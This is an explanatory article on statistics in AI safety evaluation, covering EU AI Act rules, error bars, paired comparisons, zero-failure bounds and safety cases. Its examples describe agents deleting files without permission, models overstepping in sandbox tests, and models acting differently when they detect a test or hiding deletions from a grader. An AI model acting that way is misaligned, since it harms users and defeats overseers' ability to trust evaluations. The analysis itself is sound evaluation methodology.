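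Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests. It doesn't specify any statistics.

The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI fills in some of the detail. A developer can instead use other means to show that it complies with the Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission's powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them began on 2 August 2026.

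Signatories to the Code's Safety and Security chapter make several commitments about evaluation:

- Their evaluations must have internal validity (the result is right for the test conditions), external validity (it carries over to real conditions) and reproducibility.
- They must use methods that "minimize under-elicitation and model deception", in the words of the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Under-elicitation means failing to bring out abilities that the model has.
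- They must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model, with adequate access to it. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes two exceptions, for models already shown to be comparably safe and for developers who can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The Code's glossary lists large enough samples and measures of statistical significance as ways to demonstrate internal validity. The Code also requires developers to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. According to a template METR wrote for developers, the margins are there "to account for uncertainty".

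| Document | Status | Calibration of the model | Uncertainty in the test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | No | Yes |
| AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | No | Yes |
| International Network's guide | Voluntary | For graders only | Yes |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding | No | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding | No | Not explicitly |
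| Code of Practice, Safety and Security | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | No | Yes, through validity and safety margins |

A developer could therefore follow every document in the table and never publish a calibration curve like the one OpenAI released for GPT-4.

### Error bars on a test score

Most of these documents leave the choice of statistical method to the evaluator. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes a simple set of methods. It treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a larger population of questions. If a model gets a share a of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is

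SE = √(a(1 − a)/n)

and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large. For 70% of 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points and the margin is 2.8. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, so evaluators should work out before a test whether it is large enough to detect the difference they care about.

Questions often aren't independent. A reading test may ask ten questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will get several of them wrong. Miller recommends computing clustered standard errors, which account for correlations between questions in the same group. On some popular tests, the clustered errors were more than three times as large as the ordinary ones.

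Clustering matters a lot for the test-writing method that Liu and colleagues recommend. They generated questions automatically from templates so that developers could repeat the procedure for any heading in the paper's taxonomy. The evaluator picks a heading, breaks it into narrower topics, and has a language model write test questions on each topic that follow a fixed pattern. For stereotypes, the pattern might be "Who is more likely to be [trait]?", with a list of traits to fill the gap. The model being tested answers the questions, and a rule or another model grades the answers.

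This produces thousands of questions cheaply, but they contain less information than their number suggests. Suppose an evaluator writes 20 templates and fills each one in 50 ways. If the results of two questions from the same template have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the average score is larger by a factor of

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.1 = 5.9

The 1,000 questions then give only about as much information as 170 independent ones. For a model that gets 70% right, the margin of error grows from 2.8 percentage points to 6.9. Adding templates would reduce that margin, but adding more traits to the same templates would barely change it.

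Liu and colleagues also use the procedure to generate training data. That makes it easy to fix a weakness the test has found, but questions from the same templates can no longer show whether the fix works more widely. An evaluator would need new templates, preferably written by someone else.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Many of the same questions are usually hard for both models being compared. An evaluator who compares only their average scores ignores this information. Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and computing the standard error from those differences.

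Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 640 and both wrong on 210. Model X alone is right on 90, and Model Y alone on 60. Their scores are 73% and 70%. If we treat the scores as coming from separate tests, the difference is 3 points with a margin of 4.0, so chance could explain it. The paired calculation uses only the 150 questions on which the models differ:

SE = √((0.15 − 0.03²)/1000) = 0.0122

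The margin is now 2.4 points, and the difference is larger than chance would normally produce. The evaluator gets this extra precision without further testing, but outsiders can do the calculation only if the developer publishes results for each question, and most system cards give only averages.

TrustGen loses some of this advantage because its questions change between rounds of testing, so evaluators can pair results only within a round. Huang and colleagues accept such drawbacks because they think fixed tests can't keep up with new models.

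Huang and colleagues also propose guiding principles for trustworthy generative models, which they drew from a review of laws, government policies and companies' own standards, with contributions from technical, ethical and legal specialists. Existing rules conflict, and some apply to all AI while others cover only one field, such as healthcare, so the principles are meant as a common reference that companies and regulators can adapt. Principles this general help a developer decide which qualities to test, but they give little guidance on how many questions to use or how to report the result. Huang and colleagues also warn that a high TrustGen score doesn't mean a model is trustworthy in every context.

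### Two kinds of accuracy

The right error bar also depends on what the evaluator wants to know. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in a test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The best estimate may be the same for both, but the uncertainty differs.

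Let μ be the chance that a model answers a given question correctly. With n questions and k attempts at each, the squared standard errors are

benchmark: average of μ(1 − μ) / (nk)

generalized: variance of μ / n + average of μ(1 − μ) / (nk)

The term in both formulas comes from the randomness of the model's answers. The variance of μ comes from which questions happened to be in the test, so it matters only if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond those questions.

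Suppose a test has 200 questions. The model always gets 120 of them right, always gets 40 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 40 right. Its accuracy is 70% by either definition.

| Attempts per question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 points | 6.4 points |
| 10 | 1.0 points | 5.6 points |

Repeating the same questions removes most of the uncertainty about a model's accuracy on this test, but hardly any about its accuracy on similar questions. If a developer ran the test ten times and reported a margin of one point, that margin would be correct for the benchmark, but readers would probably think it described the model in general. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, NIST found pairs of models whose benchmark accuracy differed significantly but whose generalized accuracy didn't.

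NIST also tested a statistical model that gives each question a difficulty and each language model an ability. Using results from 22 language models, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it required extra assumptions. It also separated variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when answering the same question repeatedly than they were on the arguments, but their accuracy varied more from one question to another. A user could learn to avoid the kind of table problem that a model always gets wrong, which is harder to do when the failures are random.

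### Does the test measure the right thing?

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures what it is said to measure, and even a precise score can lack it. TrustGen's honesty score has limited construct validity because it leaves out confidence.

In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They had 29 experts read the papers and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Many benchmarks were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning or harmlessness, that the papers did not clearly define.

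The sample is large enough to show that error bars were rare in published benchmark research, but it doesn't cover system cards or commercial leaderboards, where practice may differ. A low share of statistical tests also isn't itself evidence of poor construct validity, since a paper could define its subject carefully but omit error bars, or calculate them correctly for a score that doesn't measure that subject.

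Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers define the quality they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it, and justify the link between the tasks and the quality. They also want designers to examine models' errors. These might show, for example, that a model failed half the questions on a reasoning test because it wrote its answers in the wrong format, in which case the score partly measures formatting.

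### No failures in 300 trials

Evaluators often test alignment by looking for rare failures, and the usual standard error formula is misleading when they find none. Suppose an agent completes 300 independent trials and never deletes a file without permission. The observed failure rate is zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator had proved that the agent would never do so.

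A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making this result surprising. If the rate is p, the chance of no failures in 300 trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so the evaluator can rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of trials. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

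*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual formula is a poor choice more generally for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. With few results the approximation is bad, and the error bars are usually much too small. The paper recommends other methods, including Bayesian ones, which start from a prior belief about the rate and update it with the data. In the example, starting from the belief that every failure rate is equally likely gives almost exactly the same limit of 1%.

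A 1% limit on the failure rate may be reassuring or alarming, depending on how the system is used. An agent that does 50 tasks a day and deletes something without permission in 1% of them would do so once every two days on average.

### Is 3.1% better than 3.3%?

In the sandbox test that Anthropic used for its low-risk rating, Claude Mythos 5.2 overstepped in 3.1% of scenarios and Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%. Suppose each figure came from 1,000 independent scenarios. The difference is 0.2 percentage points, and its standard error is

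√(0.031 × 0.969/1000 + 0.033 × 0.967/1000) = 0.0079

which gives a margin of about 1.5 points. The true rate for Mythos 5.2 could be 1.7 points lower than that of Opus 5.5 or 1.3 points higher. The test would therefore tell us almost nothing about which model oversteps less. Just to shrink the margin to 0.2 points, Anthropic would need roughly 60,000 scenarios for each model. (If both models faced the same scenarios, a paired comparison might need fewer.)

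The fall from 39% for the older Mythos 5 is much larger. With 1,000 scenarios for each model, it is 35.9 points with a margin of 3.2, so chance can't explain it. A table that prints all three percentages without margins makes the small difference look as reliable as the large one.

### What the intervals leave out

Both calculations cover sampling error, which is the chance variation in the scenarios the evaluator drew and in the model's responses. They assume that the rest of the test is sound.

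If the evaluator in the 300-trial example ran 30 scenarios ten times each, and the agent always behaves the same way in a given scenario, there are only 30 independent results, and the 95% limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. If all 300 trials are independent but the grader detects only half of all deletions, the limit doubles to about 2%. An evaluator can estimate the first effect by comparing repeated runs, and the second by planting deletions and counting how many the grader detects.

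Other errors are harder to quantify. The trials might all use tidy folders with clear names, while the agent's users have twenty years of files with names like "final_v2". No formula can predict from those trials how the agent will treat such files. A model may also act differently when it detects a test. More trials of the same kind would then give a more precise estimate only of how it behaves when tested. Even 30,000 trials without a failure, which would give a very narrow interval, would not show how the agent behaves when it detects no sign of being checked.

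The draft of AI 800-2 warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the conditions of a task. The International Network's guide notes that a model may suspect it is being tested without saying so, and that measuring this is an open research problem.

### Safety cases

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation present assumptions like these in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Some AI developers and researchers have adapted the idea, and Anthropic's August risk report has much the same form.

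A small safety case might claim that the file agent deletes files without permission in at most 1% of tasks at one company. The 300 clean trials support that claim only if three assumptions hold.

| Assumption | Supporting evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The trials resemble real tasks | A random sample of the company's past tasks | The company gives the agent a new tool |
| The grader notices deletions | It catches nearly all planted deletions | The agent finds a way to delete files that leaves no record |
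| The agent behaves the same way when it isn't being tested | Monitoring of real use finds a similar rate | Its reasoning shows that it is more careful in tests |

Someone who doubts the claim can now challenge a specific row, and the company knows which changes should prompt it to re-examine the claim. The Code of Practice similarly requires developers who decide to release a model to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold.

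The main objection is that safety cases can make guesses look like measurements. Suppose the company is 90% sure of each assumption and counts the interval as 95% reliable. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 69%, but three of those four numbers are opinions. If the company had said 80% or 95% for each assumption, the answer would be 49% or 81%. Multiplying also assumes that the steps would fail independently. Without that assumption, the original numbers are compatible with anything from 65% to 90%.

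People may also write a safety case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

The objection is strong against a single overall percentage but weaker against numbers used within the argument. In the file example, a grader that misses half the deletions doubles the limit, and repeated scenarios could raise it almost tenfold. Those figures are rough, but the company can see from them that it should write more varied scenarios before it pays for a better grader. The company may have no data on whether the agent behaves the same way outside tests, in which case "we don't know" is more informative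 than 90%.
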